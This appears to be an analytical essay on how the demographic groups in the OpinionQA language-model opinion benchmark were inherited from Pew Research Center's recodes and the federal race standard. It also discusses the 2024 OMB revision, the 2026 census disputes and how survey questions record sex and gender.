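A pollster can't weight a sample by a category without a target share for it in the population, and for most conceivable categories no trustworthy share exists. A share from a differently worded question can be worse than none. Keeter and colleagues report that far more people identify as Afro-Latino when Pew asks them directly than report being both Black and Hispanic on the census form. Suppose 3% of a sample said yes to the direct question, and the pollster took a target of 1% from the census form. Raking would then cut each of those people to a third of their weight, although nothing was wrong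 with the sample. A pollster who changes a category used for weighting therefore needs a new population share for it, so it is easiest to leave the category unchanged.

Researchers can still report results for categories that aren't used in weighting. Pew could publish the opinions of dog owners using weights based on characteristics such as age and education, but it couldn't correct the sample if it had recruited too many dog owners.

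Recruitment also favours established categories. Tian and colleagues note that Pew made extra efforts to recruit Hispanic adults in 2019, Black adults in 2022 and Asian adults in 2023. The additional respondents reduce chance error in those rows, while a row for Iranian Americans would still have too few respondents to be reliable.

### Religion and party, where Pew supplies its own targets

The government does not measure religion or party affiliation, so Pew can't take weighting targets for them from the census. It produces the targets from its own National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS), which it runs every year to weight its other samples. For both traits, Pew writes the question and estimates how many people belong in each category.

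That leaves Pew free to revise its categories, and its religion question shows how much revisions can affect results. Pew's older question, based on one from Gallup, offered Protestant, Roman Catholic, Jewish, Mormon and Orthodox. Pew added "Muslim" in 2003. In 2007 it added "Hindu" and "Buddhist", partly because of immigration from Asia, along with "atheist", "agnostic" and "nothing in particular". Until then, people without a religion had to volunteer that themselves. The share of unaffiliated people rose from about 12% to 16% with the new question. Keeter and colleagues suggest that some people with loose ties to a faith identified as unaffiliated once the list included such options.

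If a pollster had weighted answers to the new question to match the share from the old one, each unaffiliated person would have counted as only three-quarters of a person (12/16). Pew runs its own reference survey, so it can change the question and the target together, but there is no official count to check the target against.

OpinionQA's religion rows also reflect the limits of Pew's sample sizes. Judaism, Islam, Buddhism and Hinduism each get one category, while Christianity gets several. Keeter and colleagues explain that a typical sample has too few members of the smaller faiths to look at each in detail. Pew grouped Sunni and Shia Muslims together for this reason, regardless of whether they agree with one another.

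### What Pew releases

Before it publishes a dataset, Pew Research Center makes some variables coarser to protect panelists' confidentiality and withholds some of the original questions. In its codebook, a date of birth becomes one of four age bands and a ZIP code becomes one of four regions. Anyone who had both the birth date and the ZIP code could probably identify many panelists.

The danger of being identified is real. Keeter and colleagues recall that during World War II the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans, which helped the government find and incarcerate them. A temporary change in the law had made this legal. People who answer questions about religion and citizenship have good reason to want the published file to be vague.

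Sample size, as well as privacy, is a reason for broad categories. Keeter and colleagues call the choice of age bands "somewhat arbitrary" and say it depends on the purpose of the analysis and on having enough people in each band. OpinionQA uses the four age bands in Pew's codebook, so the benchmark's age groups reflect a pollster's judgment about useful sample sizes.

A benchmark author can merge coarsened categories, such as the South and the Midwest, but can't split them, so the region variable can't be used to separate Texas from Florida. Some detail is also missing from the original answers. The codebook's race question has a single option for Indian, Chinese, Filipino and Vietnamese respondents, so even the uncoarsened answers would not identify Vietnamese Americans as a separate group.

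### What the benchmark authors chose

Santurkar and colleagues give good reasons for using polls: experts choose the topics, the wording is careful, and multiple-choice answers are easy to compare with a model's. These are mostly reasons for using Pew's questions. When they describe how they built the dataset, they list the twelve demographic attributes without arguing for them.

OpinionQA selects only some of the variables in Pew's codebook as attributes. It leaves out country of birth, voter registration, volunteering, internet use, whether someone lives in a metropolitan area and whether a Christian is born-again or evangelical.

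Because OpinionQA leaves out the born-again question, evangelicals share the "Protestant" row with mainline and historically Black churches, and the table can't show how closely a model matches evangelicals alone. Keeter and colleagues describe White evangelical Protestants as a mainstay of the Republican Party, whose candidates routinely receive more than 80% of the group's votes. Pew sometimes compares different Protestant traditions for this reason.

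The other decision was to merge categories. Pew's codebook has nine income bands and a recode with three, while OpinionQA has five, so someone combined bands after release, presumably Santurkar and colleagues. The religion variable has fourteen codes, and OpinionQA's twelve categories leave out two of them, one for Unitarians and one for people who volunteered only that they were "Christian". Respondents with these codes may have been put in "Other" or left out of the religion rows, and neither suits those who identify as Christian.

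The choice of groups also affected which questions were selected. The steering test's 500 questions are ones on which the groups often disagree, so a question that divides people born abroad from people born in the United States, but hardly divides the listed groups, would have had little chance of selection. Any study that reuses the 500 questions is therefore still shaped by the original choice of groups, even if it sorts the respondents differently.

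### Who reuses the groups, and why

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) reuses 22 OpinionQA groups and the set of 500 questions. Its method adds a small module to a language model. The module learns from several groups how answers to some questions predict answers to others, then estimates a new group's views from 15 or 20 examples. On average, its alignment scores were 7.1% higher than those of the next-best method.

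They chose these surveys because earlier researchers had used them to show how models fail diverse populations, so the surveys could also measure progress. That explains the use of OpinionQA but not the choice of these 22 groups. They define a group as "any collection of agents", which would have allowed almost any other division. One of the groups in their results, "College graduate/some postgrad", exactly matches the label in Pew's codebook for people whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree.

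The inherited groups also complicate the experiment because they overlap. Each respondent has a sex, a region, a party and so on. Zhao and colleagues trained the module on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest, but if "Republican" is in the training set and "Conservative" is in the test set, many of the same people are in both. The comparison between methods is still fair where both used the same split, as the method and its closest rival did. It is less certain how well the module would predict the views of people entirely absent from its training data.

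*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) reuses OpinionQA, among other datasets, to compare models with human annotators who try to guess other people's opinions. The annotators, like the models, must rely on the category to know whose opinions to imagine. Across OpinionQA and a second dataset, the annotators' average error was 0.250, against 0.204 for GPT-4, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The paper warns against reading much into the models' success, because people are known to be poor at predicting the opinions of the opposite party.

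*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) introduced SubPOP, a survey dataset 6.5 times larger than existing ones, for training models to predict the answers of subpopulations. Training on it reduced the distance between the models' answers and people's by 32–46% compared with the best alternatives. The paper's reason for training on survey groups is that polls explicitly link a group identity with an opinion, while the text that models normally learn from rarely does. This is sensible, but it applies equally to groups defined in other ways. The choice of categories matters more in training than in a test, because a developer who trains on such data builds its categories into the model.

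SimBench and *Necessary for What?* keep OpinionQA's groups or polls, but *Beyond Marginal Distributions* takes its ten groups from OpinionGPT, a set of model add-ons that other researchers trained on Reddit forums where people ask questions of groups such as Germans, women and conservatives. The paper then looks for matching respondents in the World Values Survey. It says the two sources correspond closely enough for a like-for-like comparison, and it drops teenagers because the survey has none.

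The paper abandoned Pew's categories but still used inherited ones. It took its definition of "old people", respondents born in or before 1980, from a Reddit forum. "Liberal" means a position of 1 to 3 on a ten-point scale from left to right, and "conservative" means 8 to 10, so respondents from 4 to 7 belong to neither group. The paper prints these rules in a table, so readers can at least see them.

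### How common is it to say who the groups are?

Papers print their rules for demographic categories less often than one might hope. Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Missing the Margins*, reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups. They searched for work available before December 2024 and narrowed 615 distinct results to empirical studies of text-only models. Three of the researchers then coded each paper for the attributes and categories it used and for its conclusion.

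Gender and race were the most studied attributes. On average across attributes, 38% of papers did not fully report the categories they used. For example, a paper might study gender without listing the genders. Reporting was worst for nationality and class. Only 22% of the papers included any gender besides male and female. Some of the reported lists are odd. A paper by Zheng divides gender into "Male", "Female" and "LGBTQ", which leaves it unclear where a gay man belongs.

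Many papers also leave open which population they are about:

| Population studied | Papers | Share concluding that models are representative |
|---|---|---|
| Not defined | 75 | 45% |
| United States, stated | 54 | 22% |
| United States, implied | 34 | 14% |
| Other stated populations | 39 | 23% |
| The whole world | 9 | 11% |

The 34 papers in the "implied" row never name the United States as their population. Sen and colleagues inferred it from categories such as "Native American" or "Republican". A researcher who copies an American list of categories also adopts the United States as the population, perhaps without noticing.

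Papers that don't define a population report success about twice as often as those that state they are about the United States. Sen and colleagues argue that the field has an inflated view of how representative models are, but part of this gap comes from how the reviewers classified papers. Many of the papers with no defined population propose a technique for removing bias, and the reviewers counted such a paper as positive if its technique worked. The same caution applies to race, where 47% of papers with a positive conclusion did not report their racial categories, against 9% of those with a negative one.

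OpinionQA does well by these standards because it names its population and prints its categories. In their closing remarks, Sen and colleagues call some demographic categories arbitrary and say researchers should also account for how people constructed them and how the definitions affect later uses.

### Should a benchmark inherit its groups?

Reusing existing survey categories has clear advantages. Zhao and colleagues could test their method on the same 22 groups as Santurkar and colleagues. If they had used new income bands or a new list of religions, nobody could have told whether a higher score came from a better method or from easier groups. Pew and the Census Bureau have also put far more work into their questions than a team building a benchmark could. Their weights are based on real population data, so the results for people under 50 don't just reflect those who like filling in surveys.

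No one involved chose the demographic categories for the purpose of judging a model. OMB wanted consistent federal statistics, and the Census Bureau had to count everyone. Pew wanted to describe the American public without revealing its panelists' identities. Santurkar and colleagues wanted to evaluate models, but they worked with the data Pew had released.

The population data are also a reason to keep Pew's weights, but not necessarily the inherited table's rows, because a benchmark author can apply those weights to any variable in the file. Weighting limits Pew's choice of questions much more than it limits anyone's choice of rows. For example, Santurkar and colleagues suggest that base models resemble one another because they all learned from snapshots of the internet, so a benchmark could test how well such models match people who are never online. Pew's codebook has a variable that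 identifies these people. Their row would be small and therefore noisy, but so is the table's row for Orthodox Christians.

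## Race and ethnicity

A respondent's race is easier to trace from a questionnaire to a benchmark row than any other attribute, because OMB publishes its standard and Pew publishes its recodes. The official categories are also in dispute. The federal government adopted new ones in 2024, and by late 2026 the Census Bureau was planning to leave race out of the 2030 census.

### Three versions of the federal standard

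OMB issued Directive 15 in 1977, largely because federal agencies had new duties to enforce civil rights laws and needed consistent data on race. It has revised the directive twice.

| Version | Minimum categories | People of mixed ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Race: American Indian or Alaskan Native; Asian or Pacific Islander; Black; White. Ethnicity: Hispanic origin or not | One category, the one that best matches how their community sees them |
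| 1997 | Race: the four of 1977, but with Asians now separate from Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, which makes five. Ethnicity: Hispanic or not | As many races as they choose |
| 2024 | A single question with seven options: the five races of 1997, Hispanic or Latino, and a new category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin | As many categories as they choose |

The 1997 version also made self-identification the preferred method of recording race and ethnicity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). The census had moved toward self-identification earlier. Before 1960, census takers went door to door and sometimes decided a person's race from their appearance or their acceptance in the community, according to *Counting Race* (Tian, Lopez and colleagues, 2025).

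From 1977 to 2024, the federal definition of White covered people with origins in Europe, the Middle East or North Africa. The wording goes back to immigration law and lawsuits of the early 1900s, according to Pew Research Center's *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (2026). OMB considered a separate category in 1997 but rejected it because the public didn't agree on how to define it, for example by shared language or by geography.

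The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) describes its race and ethnicity categories as "sociopolitical constructs" and says they are not an attempt to define race biologically or genetically. Someone who reads a benchmark's "Asian" row as the outlook of a naturally distinct group therefore claims more than the officials who maintain the category.

### Five respondents and one recode

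Pew's codebook of December 2019 falls in the middle of the period that OpinionQA covers. Pew Research Center first asks whether the respondent is of Hispanic, Latino or Spanish origin. It then asks about race and accepts up to four answers from a short list: White, Black or African American, Asian or Asian American, or some other race. Two recodes turn the answers into published variables, and together they work like this:

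1. A respondent who names one race gets that race. Native American, Pacific Islander and "Hispanic" given as a race all become "some other race".
2. A respondent who names two or more races becomes "Mixed Race".
3. Non-Hispanic people whose only race is White or Black keep that label. All other non-Hispanic people who named a race become "Other".
4. A respondent whose answer isn't a race becomes "Don't know/Refused".
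5. Anyone who said yes to the Hispanic question becomes "Hispanic", whatever the earlier steps produced.

Five imaginary respondents would come out as follows.

| Respondent | Hispanic? | Race answer | Race variable | Race and ethnicity variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanese American | No | White | White | White |
| Afro-Dominican | Yes | Black | Black | Hispanic |
| Child of a Black and an Asian parent | No | Black, Asian | Mixed Race | Other |
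| Native American | No | Some other race | Some other race | Other |
| Someone who objects to the question | No | "Human" | Refused | Refused |

Pew lists "Arab" and "Middle Eastern" as examples under "White", so a Lebanese American who follows these examples would count as White. She might instead choose "some other race" and write in "Lebanese". Pew's staff recode some of these written answers by hand, but the codebook doesn't explain how and gives only an email address for questions. If they left her answer unchanged, she would count as "Other".

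The order of the steps determines how the Afro-Dominican respondent is classified. The last step overrides his answer about race, so the "Black" category of the combined variable contains no Black Latinos. If Pew had applied the steps in a different order, his answers about policing or housing would have counted in the "Black" row. There are decent reasons for either order, but a reader who sees only the row labels can't tell that Pew chose one.

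Naming a second race is enough to move a respondent to "Other". Someone with a Black and an Asian parent who names both races would be counted there, as would someone who ticked Black and White, even if everyone they meet treats them as Black. Pew's list has no Native American category, so a Native American respondent has to volunteer her race or write it in, and she is then also counted as "Other".

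The codebook lists "American, Human, purple" as examples of answers that aren't races. A person who answers "human" is left out of the racial categories, though presumably still counted in the national total. If the same person had said yes to the Hispanic question, the last rule would have classified them as Hispanic, and that category would not show their answer about race. Refusing to answer the Hispanic question has the same effect as answering no.

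People who answer "human" when asked their race may well have distinctive opinions about race. In a June 2025 poll, Tian and colleagues asked opponents of official race questions for their reasons, and 12% said that all humans are equal, sometimes in phrases such as "all one race" or "all human". Tables of opinions by race leave out people who answer "human" for this reason.

### Who is in the "Other" row

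The four-way variable can't be the direct source of OpinionQA's racial categories, because it puts Asians in "Other" while OpinionQA gives them a separate row. Santurkar and colleagues don't name the variable they used. They could have combined Pew's separate race and Hispanic variables, or used a different recode that came with some of the polls. The choice matters for the Afro-Dominican, who is Hispanic in one of Pew's variables and Black in the other.

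A separate Asian category also changes the makeup of "Other". In the 2020 census figures that Tian and colleagues give, 57.8% of the population was White, 18.7% Hispanic, 12.1% Black, 5.9% Asian and 4.1% multiracial, with Hispanics counted only once. That leaves about 1.4% for everyone else. In a sample with those proportions, Pew's four-way rule would put 11.4% of people in "Other", and slightly more than half of them would be Asian. If Asians had their own category, "Other" would shrink to 5.5% of the sample, and about three-quarters of it would be multiracial.

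Pew words its question differently from the census and surveys only adults, so the shares in its data will differ somewhat from the census shares. Still, OpinionQA's "Other" score probably covers mostly people who named more than one race. Native Americans are a small part of this group, so a model could badly misjudge their views without changing the score much.

### Thirty people in a row of a thousand

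The same thing can happen in a large category with a familiar name. Suppose a poll puts 1,000 people in the "White" category, and 600 of them agree with some statement. Thirty of the 1,000 are of Middle Eastern origin, and only six of those 30, or 20%, agree. If the pollster moves all 30 to their own category, 594 of the remaining 970 agree, so the "White" figure hardly changes, rising from 60% to 61.2%.

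In general, if a hidden part makes up a share $f$ of a category, and $p$ and $p_{\text{hidden}}$ are the shares who agree in the whole category and in the hidden part, then removing the hidden part changes the category's figure by

$$p_{\text{rest}} - p = \frac{f}{1-f}\,(p - p_{\text{hidden}})$$

Here that is 0.03/0.97 × 0.4, or 1.2 percentage points. Even if none of the thirty had agreed, the figure would have risen by less than two points.

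For a yes-or-no question, OpinionQA's alignment score is 1 minus the gap between the two shares. A model that gives "agree" a probability of 60% scores as follows:

| People compared with the model | Share who agree | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "White" under the old rule | 60% | 1.0 |
| "White" without the thirty | 61.2% | 0.99 |
| The thirty people of Middle Eastern origin | 20% | 0.6 |

The model appears to match perfectly under the old rule, and almost perfectly with most of the people in the category under the new one. Its poor match with the other thirty people is visible only when they have their own row. A researcher who tested the old category's accuracy by checking how much the result for "White" changed would conclude that the boundary made no difference, which would be correct for the majority.

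Pew Research Center estimates that people of Middle Eastern or North African origin made up 0.9% to 1.5% of the US population in 2024. If all of them counted as White, they would make up about 1.6% to 2.6% of that category, so a share of 3% is a little high. A smaller hidden group would affect the score for "White" even less.

Sampling error is a serious problem for the new row. With 30 respondents, a result of 20% has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, so the model's true alignment with this population on this question could be from about 0.46 to 0.74. A Pew poll of 10,000 people might include 90 to 150 respondents of Middle Eastern or North African origin, enough for a rough estimate. But Pew's public race variables don't identify them, so a benchmark author can't add the row later.

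### Answers that depend on the question

A new box on the form wouldn't catch everyone whose ancestry fits it, either. In 2015 the Census Bureau ran the National Content Test, a trial of new race questions with a sample of 1.2 million housing units. One version of the form offered "Middle Eastern or North African". Of the people whose origins fell within the Bureau's working definition, 76% chose it, as Pew Research Center reports. The share varied widely by origin:

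| Origin | Chose Middle Eastern or North African |
|---|---|
| Yemeni | 99% |
| Egyptian | 92% |
| Iranian | 85% |
| Syrian | 72% |
| Lebanese | 69% |
| Israeli | 39% |

In the worked example, about 23 of the thirty would move to the new row, and the other seven would stay in "White" or go elsewhere. Those seven might also differ from the 23 in their opinions. Lebanese Americans would be split between rows, so the table would still not show their views as a whole.

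Even the size of the population depends on the definition. Pew Research Center counts 3.1 million people by ancestry. Adding people born in the region raises the total to 3.7 million, adding those who speak one of its languages at home raises it to 4.2 million, and adding those who report an origin there as their race raises it to 4.5 million. The total reaches 5.2 million when it also includes people who live with a parent or grandparent who meets one of these tests. A pollster weighting a sample by this category would have to choose a target from these figures, the highest of which is two-thirds larger than the lowest.

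The older categories have a similar problem with Hispanic respondents. According to the Office of Management and Budget, 43.5% of the people who identified as Hispanic in the 2020 census, more than 23 million, either gave no race or were recorded only as "Some Other Race". A Census Bureau branch chief told an advisory committee that the bureau's research had predicted these results, according to an Associated Press story published in The Independent as *Census ready to study combining race, ethnicity questions* (2022).

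These answers have little effect on Pew's "Hispanic" category, because the last rule of the recode puts all Hispanic respondents there, including those who skip the race question. But they make it hard to compare Black, White and Indigenous Latinos, because a large share of Latino respondents have no usable race data, and those who did name a race may not be typical of the rest.

People also change their answers when the form changes. While preparing the 2024 standard, a federal working group interviewed Afro-Latino participants who had all selected both "Hispanic or Latino" and "Black or African American" when they signed up. When interviewers showed them a single question that listed both categories, about half selected only "Hispanic or Latino". Their ancestry and presumably their views had not changed, but a dataset built on the second form would have recorded only about half of them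 as both.

A panelist's racial category can also change between Pew polls. Pew Research Center takes each panelist's race from their most recent answer to a separate profile survey instead of asking in every poll. Someone who selected only "White" in 2018 and added a second race in 2020 would move from the "White" row to "Other". OpinionQA pools polls from 2017 to 2021, so that person's answers could count in both rows. Researchers who compared the rows over time might mistake the change in category for a shift in opinion.

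### The case for the 2024 revision, and against it

OMB's main argument for changing the standard was that the old questions didn't fit a growing number of people. In the National Content Test, a combined question confused fewer people and greatly reduced the number of Hispanic respondents who chose "Some Other Race". The working group received more than 20,000 comments, and nearly all of those on the Middle Eastern and North African category supported it. Many commenters said that counting people from these regions as White didn't reflect their lives.

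Some supporters had practical uses in mind. Meghan Maury-Fox, who served on the committee that helped write the standard, gave an example in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). Earlier data had shown that Black and Latino communities used federal food assistance less than their eligibility would suggest. With more detailed categories, researchers could find out whether language barriers were keeping particular communities away.

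One group of critics worried that a combined question would lower the count of Afro-Latinos, because people who are both Hispanic and Black might tick only one option. The working group's interviews seem to support this concern, but the much larger National Content Test doesn't. Its estimates of Afro-Latinos did not differ significantly between the combined and separate questions, and the estimate was slightly higher when the combined question included detailed checkboxes and write-in space. The layout of the form may matter more than whether it has one question or two. OMB adopted the combined question and called for more research on this point.

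Other commenters objected that the combined question treats "Hispanic" as a race. Helen Hatab Samhan, a retired executive of the Arab American Institute, raised a related concern in 2022. The Independent reported that she wanted the Middle Eastern and North African category but would have preferred it as an ethnicity, as Hispanic then was. OMB responded by no longer distinguishing race from ethnicity, so agencies must now report all seven as "race and/or ethnicity" categories. This avoids classifying "Hispanic" as one or the other, though survey respondents may still be unsure which it is.

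Commenters also disagreed about where the Middle East ends, and some wanted Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese in the new category. OMB left them out of its listed examples because most people with those origins hadn't chosen the category in the 2015 test. This seems sensible for a standard based on self-identification, but it makes the outcome depend on how people understood an unfamiliar label in 2015.

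Pollsters would need a new recode for the combined question. Under Pew's 2019 rules, a second race makes someone "Mixed Race". If Pew asked the combined question and kept that rule, an Afro-Dominican who ticked "Hispanic" and "Black" would move from "Hispanic" to "Other". To keep him in "Hispanic", Pew would have to let that box override the others, which fits poorly with the new standard's instruction to treat the categories equally. Pew would also need to assign a category to a Lebanese American who ticked the new "Middle Eastern or North African" box, and anyone who wanted benchmark scores comparable with earlier ones would probably count her as "White" again.

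A more fundamental objection is that the government shouldn't refine its racial categories because doing so entrenches race. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by Russ Vought, now the director of OMB, made this case in a May 2026 document that Talking Points Memo quotes at length. The think tank argues that diversity offices can't set racial targets, and nobody can defend racially drawn congressional districts in court, unless the federal government first sorts people into categories. It also argues that more categories produce more grievances and encourage policies based on "race essentialism".

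Part of this objection is plausible. Official categories can help create the populations they describe, as happened with "Hispanic". Middle Eastern and North African community groups wanted a category partly because it would make them more visible. It would also give them statistics to cite and perhaps, in time, a stronger sense of shared identity.

The claim that finer categories promote essentialism is weaker. People can believe that each race has its own nature just as easily with four categories as with seven, and coarse categories hide evidence against that belief. The 2024 standard requires agencies to collect detail within each category unless they obtain an exemption. If the figures showed that Yemeni and Lebanese Americans disagreed, it would be harder to speak of a single Middle Eastern outlook. The think tank mostly objects to what governments do with the figures, and someone could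 accept its entire complaint and still want to know whether a language model misjudges Arab Americans.

### From delay to a census without race

Under the 2024 standard, federal agencies had to write action plans for adopting the new categories. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) extended the deadline for the plans from September 2025 to March 2026, and then to March 2027. When OMB announced the second extension, it said it was making no additional changes to the deadlines for implementing the standard. The Congressional Research Service gives the final deadline as 28 March 2029, but a letter from the advocacy group Census Quality Reinforcement gives it as September 2029.

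The 2027 American Community Survey (ACS), which the Census Bureau sends to a sample of households every year, was to be the first large test of the new question. The Census Project's *Federal Register Notice on Puerto Rico Community Survey and ACS Revisions* (2025) records that the Bureau's proposed content for that survey still included the updated question in December 2025. In May 2026 the Bureau decided to use the 1997 standards instead.

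The reversal was easy to miss. The U.S. Census Bureau's *The American Community Survey and the Puerto Rico Community Survey* (2026), published on 14 May, is a routine request for comments. The Census Project's *Follow-up FRN on the ACS and Puerto Rico Community Survey* (2026) complains that the notice omits a key part of the earlier one "without explanation". The Bureau had put the decision in a supporting statement filed with OMB. A reply to Anderson's *The latest FRN on the ACS and PRCS*, a thread on a forum for users of federal data, quotes the passage in which the Bureau gives OMB's March 2026 extension as the reason.

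That reason is weak because OMB had postponed the plans, not the switch to the new categories, and the Bureau had been testing the question for more than a decade. Census Quality Reinforcement made this point in a letter posted by the DC Sociological Society, and argued that the technical evidence still favoured using the new standards in 2027. Maury-Fox told Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning news site, that the decision felt "very political". OMB and the Bureau didn't answer the site's questions.

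In September 2026 the Bureau went further and proposed dropping questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. Every census since 1790 has recorded race in some form. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) calls for a "colorblind" count and describes race as an "immaterial" personal characteristic. According to Education Week's *Changes to Census Could Affect School Funding, Programs* (2026), the proposal also cites President Trump's January 2025 order to end diversity programmes as a reason such data has become less significant.

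Civil rights advocates and researchers replied that governments need the figures to redraw voting districts and enforce laws against discrimination, according to Texas Public Radio's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). Hands Off Our Census (2026), a coalition that campaigns against the proposal, counted 149,928 comments received by the Bureau by the time comments closed on 2 November. It found that more than 91% of the comments on the race questions opposed removing those questions. People who write to a federal agency are not a random sample of the country, so this percentage is weak evidence of national opinion.

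The Bureau appears determined to go ahead. Internal drafts of a final rule, described in Talking Points Memo's *The Census Bureau’s Eyebrow-Raising Justification for Sweeping 2030 Changes*, contain a different argument from the one about colour-blindness. The Bureau cites the internment of Japanese Americans and the surveillance of Arab Americans after September 2001 as cases in which the government used census data against a disfavoured minority. Critics find this argument hard to accept from an administration that has carried out mass deportations, but there is a real danger that census data could be misused in this way.

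The plan could still fail. The Bureau had not published the final rule when Talking Points Memo reported on the drafts, and lawsuits are likely. The Bureau must send Congress the census topics by April 2027 and the exact questions by April 2028. Congress has the final say over the census, and a president who takes office in 2029 could try to reverse the changes.

OpinionQA's scores won't change as a result, because its respondents answered years ago. Future benchmarks could be affected, because Pew weights its samples to match official population shares. The drafts allow the ACS to keep asking about race, but some commenters pointed out that the ACS covers only a sample and relies on the full census to turn its answers into population estimates. Without a full count by race, the targets for Pew's racial categories would become less reliable every year. The existing targets are also imperfect,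 because the 2020 census undercounted Hispanic people by about 5%, according to a government audit that Education Week cites. A poll weighted to match that count without correction would give them too little weight.

A Middle Eastern and North African row would be even harder to establish. If the ACS doesn't offer the category in 2027, there will be no official figure for the share of people who choose it. Pew could estimate that share from its own reference survey, as it does for religion.

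### Whether the government should ask at all

Americans are divided over whether the federal government should ask about race in its surveys. When Tian and colleagues asked US adults in June 2025, before the Bureau made its proposal, 46% said it should, 33% said it shouldn't and 21% weren't sure. More supported asking about age (66%) and citizenship (62%). Only 3% said they had heard a lot about the changes to the categories.

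Republicans and people who lean towards the party were more likely than Democrats and their leaners to want the question, by 52% to 43%, contrary to what the later dispute would suggest. Among opponents of the question, 9% of Democrats and fewer than 1% of Republicans worried that someone would misuse the data, a fear that also appears in the Bureau's drafts. One respondent thought officials wanted the information "to deport people".

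Supporters mostly gave general reasons, such as wanting to know the make-up of the country (38%). Only 4% mentioned exposing inequality, the concern closest to the directive's origins in civil rights enforcement. Among opponents, 26% said race wasn't important and 9% feared discrimination. Black opponents mentioned discrimination more often than White opponents (18% to 7%). An opinion benchmark would record the same "no" for people who think race no longer matters and people who think it matters too much to trust the government with the answer.

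The poll can also show how much a racial row adds to an alignment table. Suppose a language model reproduced the national result exactly, with 46% for asking, 33% against and 21% unsure. If "unsure" counts as halfway between the other two answers, the model's alignment with each racial category would be:

| Category | Should ask | Should not ask | Remainder | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 48% | 30% | 22% | 0.975 |
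| Black | 45% | 37% | 18% | 0.975 |
| Hispanic | 40% | 37% | 23% | 0.950 |
| Asian | 54% | 27% | 19% | 0.930 |

Even on a question about race, a model with no information about race would score at least 0.93 with every category. The low score for Asians reflects their greater support for asking.

The widest gap between racial categories in support for the question was 14 points, between Asian and Hispanic adults. Adults under 50 were 12 points more likely than older adults to support it, and men were 11 points more likely than women. Age or sex alone would predict support nearly as well as race.

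## Sex and gender

OpinionQA has only two categories for sex, "Male" and "Female". Most people would be in the same category however a pollster asked, but for a small minority the category depends on the question.

### What "Male" and "Female" record

Pew Research Center's *Gender and sexual orientation* describes how Pew has changed the way it records sex and gender. In most of its telephone surveys over three decades, interviewers wrote down the sex they assumed from a respondent's voice, or asked to speak to a male or a female and recorded that. They usually didn't ask the person to confirm it. In surveys that people filled in themselves, Pew asked "Are you male or female?", without making clear whether it meant sex or gender. Since 2020 it has asked, "Do you describe yourself as a man, a woman or in some other way?"

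Researchers use "sex" for bodily characteristics such as chromosomes and reproductive organs, and "gender" for how people think of themselves. Some also ask which sex a person was assigned at birth. The choice of question matters for people such as these:

| Respondent | Interviewer's guess | "Are you male or female?" | Sex assigned at birth | Pew's question since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with a deep voice | Possibly male | Female | Female | A woman |
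| Transgender woman, whose birth certificate said male | Either | Either | Male | A woman |
| Nonbinary person (neither a man nor a woman), whose birth certificate said female | Probably female | Either, or no answer | Female | In some other way |

The US census asks for each person's sex and offers male or female. Kennedy, Khanna and colleagues point out in *He, she, they* (2025) that people who find that question hard to answer can decide for themselves which aspect of sex or gender to report. In the Stanford News article *Stanford sociologist urges rethinking of sex and gender in surveys*, the sociologist Aliya Saperstein argues that most social surveys' questions about sex and gender don't measure what their designers think they do.

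OpinionQA describes the sex variable inconsistently. In its December 2019 codebook, Pew Research Center calls the variable "self-reported sex" and gives "Are you male or female?" as its source. Santurkar and colleagues word the question as "What is the sex that you were assigned at birth?" in their list of attributes, but they call the attribute "GENDER" in their list of groups for the steering test, still with the categories "Male" and "Female".

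The relabelling hardly affects the human side of the comparison, because perhaps one or two people in a hundred would answer the two questions differently. It could affect the model more. If Santurkar and colleagues used the wording from their own list in the steering prompt that includes an answered survey question, the model had to imitate women based on a question that the women in the codebook's data never answered. The phrase "assigned at birth" appears mostly in health research and in discussions of transgender people, so it might lead a model to answer as a younger or more liberal woman would. Running the steering test with both wordings would check this.

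Two of OpinionQA's fifteen polls, which supply about an eighth of its questions, date from February and July 2021, after Pew had settled on its new question. Santurkar and colleagues list a single sex attribute for all fifteen polls and don't mention a change of variable. If either poll used the new question, the researchers must have matched "a man" with "Male" and "a woman" with "Female", and their list has no category for people who chose the third answer.

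The lack of a row for transgender people matters more for some topics than for others. Santurkar and colleagues classify 165 questions as about gender and sexuality, including one on whether greater social acceptance of transgender people is good or bad for society. A developer can see how closely a model matches men and women on that question, but not transgender people.

### How Pew chose its new question

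Pew Research Center's *Adapting how we ask about the gender of our survey respondents* describes the experiment behind the change. Pew worried that some people might feel excluded and stop taking part if there were no third answer, but also that adding one might alienate the 56% of US adults who had said in 2018 that forms should offer only "man" and "woman". Losing either group would have biased its samples.

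The researchers started from the wording of a federal crime survey, which offered "male, female or transgender". They replaced "transgender" because some nonbinary people don't use the word and because a person can be both transgender and a man. About three in ten adults also did not clearly understand the term, and Pew found no Spanish equivalent. They replaced "male" and "female" with "a man" and "a woman" to make clear that the question was about gender.

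In June and July 2020 they tested the new wording on 5,903 members of online panels that anyone can join, 972 of whom answered in Spanish. They assigned people at random to one of three versions:

| Version | Respondents |
|---|---|
| "Are you male or female?" | 1,654 |
| Sex at birth, then gender with three answers | 2,611 |
| Gender with three answers, then sex at birth | 1,638 |

If someone's answers about sex and gender didn't match, a further question asked whether both were correct. This check matters because even rare mistakes can distort a small category. Suppose 100 people in a sample of 10,000 are nonbinary and all say so. If one in 200 of the other 9,900 picks the same answer by mistake, that adds about 50 people, and a third of the category would be men and women who misclicked.

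The wording made little difference to the proportions of men and women. Among English speakers who saw the new questions, 1.5% chose the third answer or gave a gender that didn't match their sex at birth. Among Spanish speakers, 3.6% did, and they consistently confirmed their answers when asked. Pew had worried that people would use the third answer to write in words like "mother" or "scientist", but only four English speakers did.

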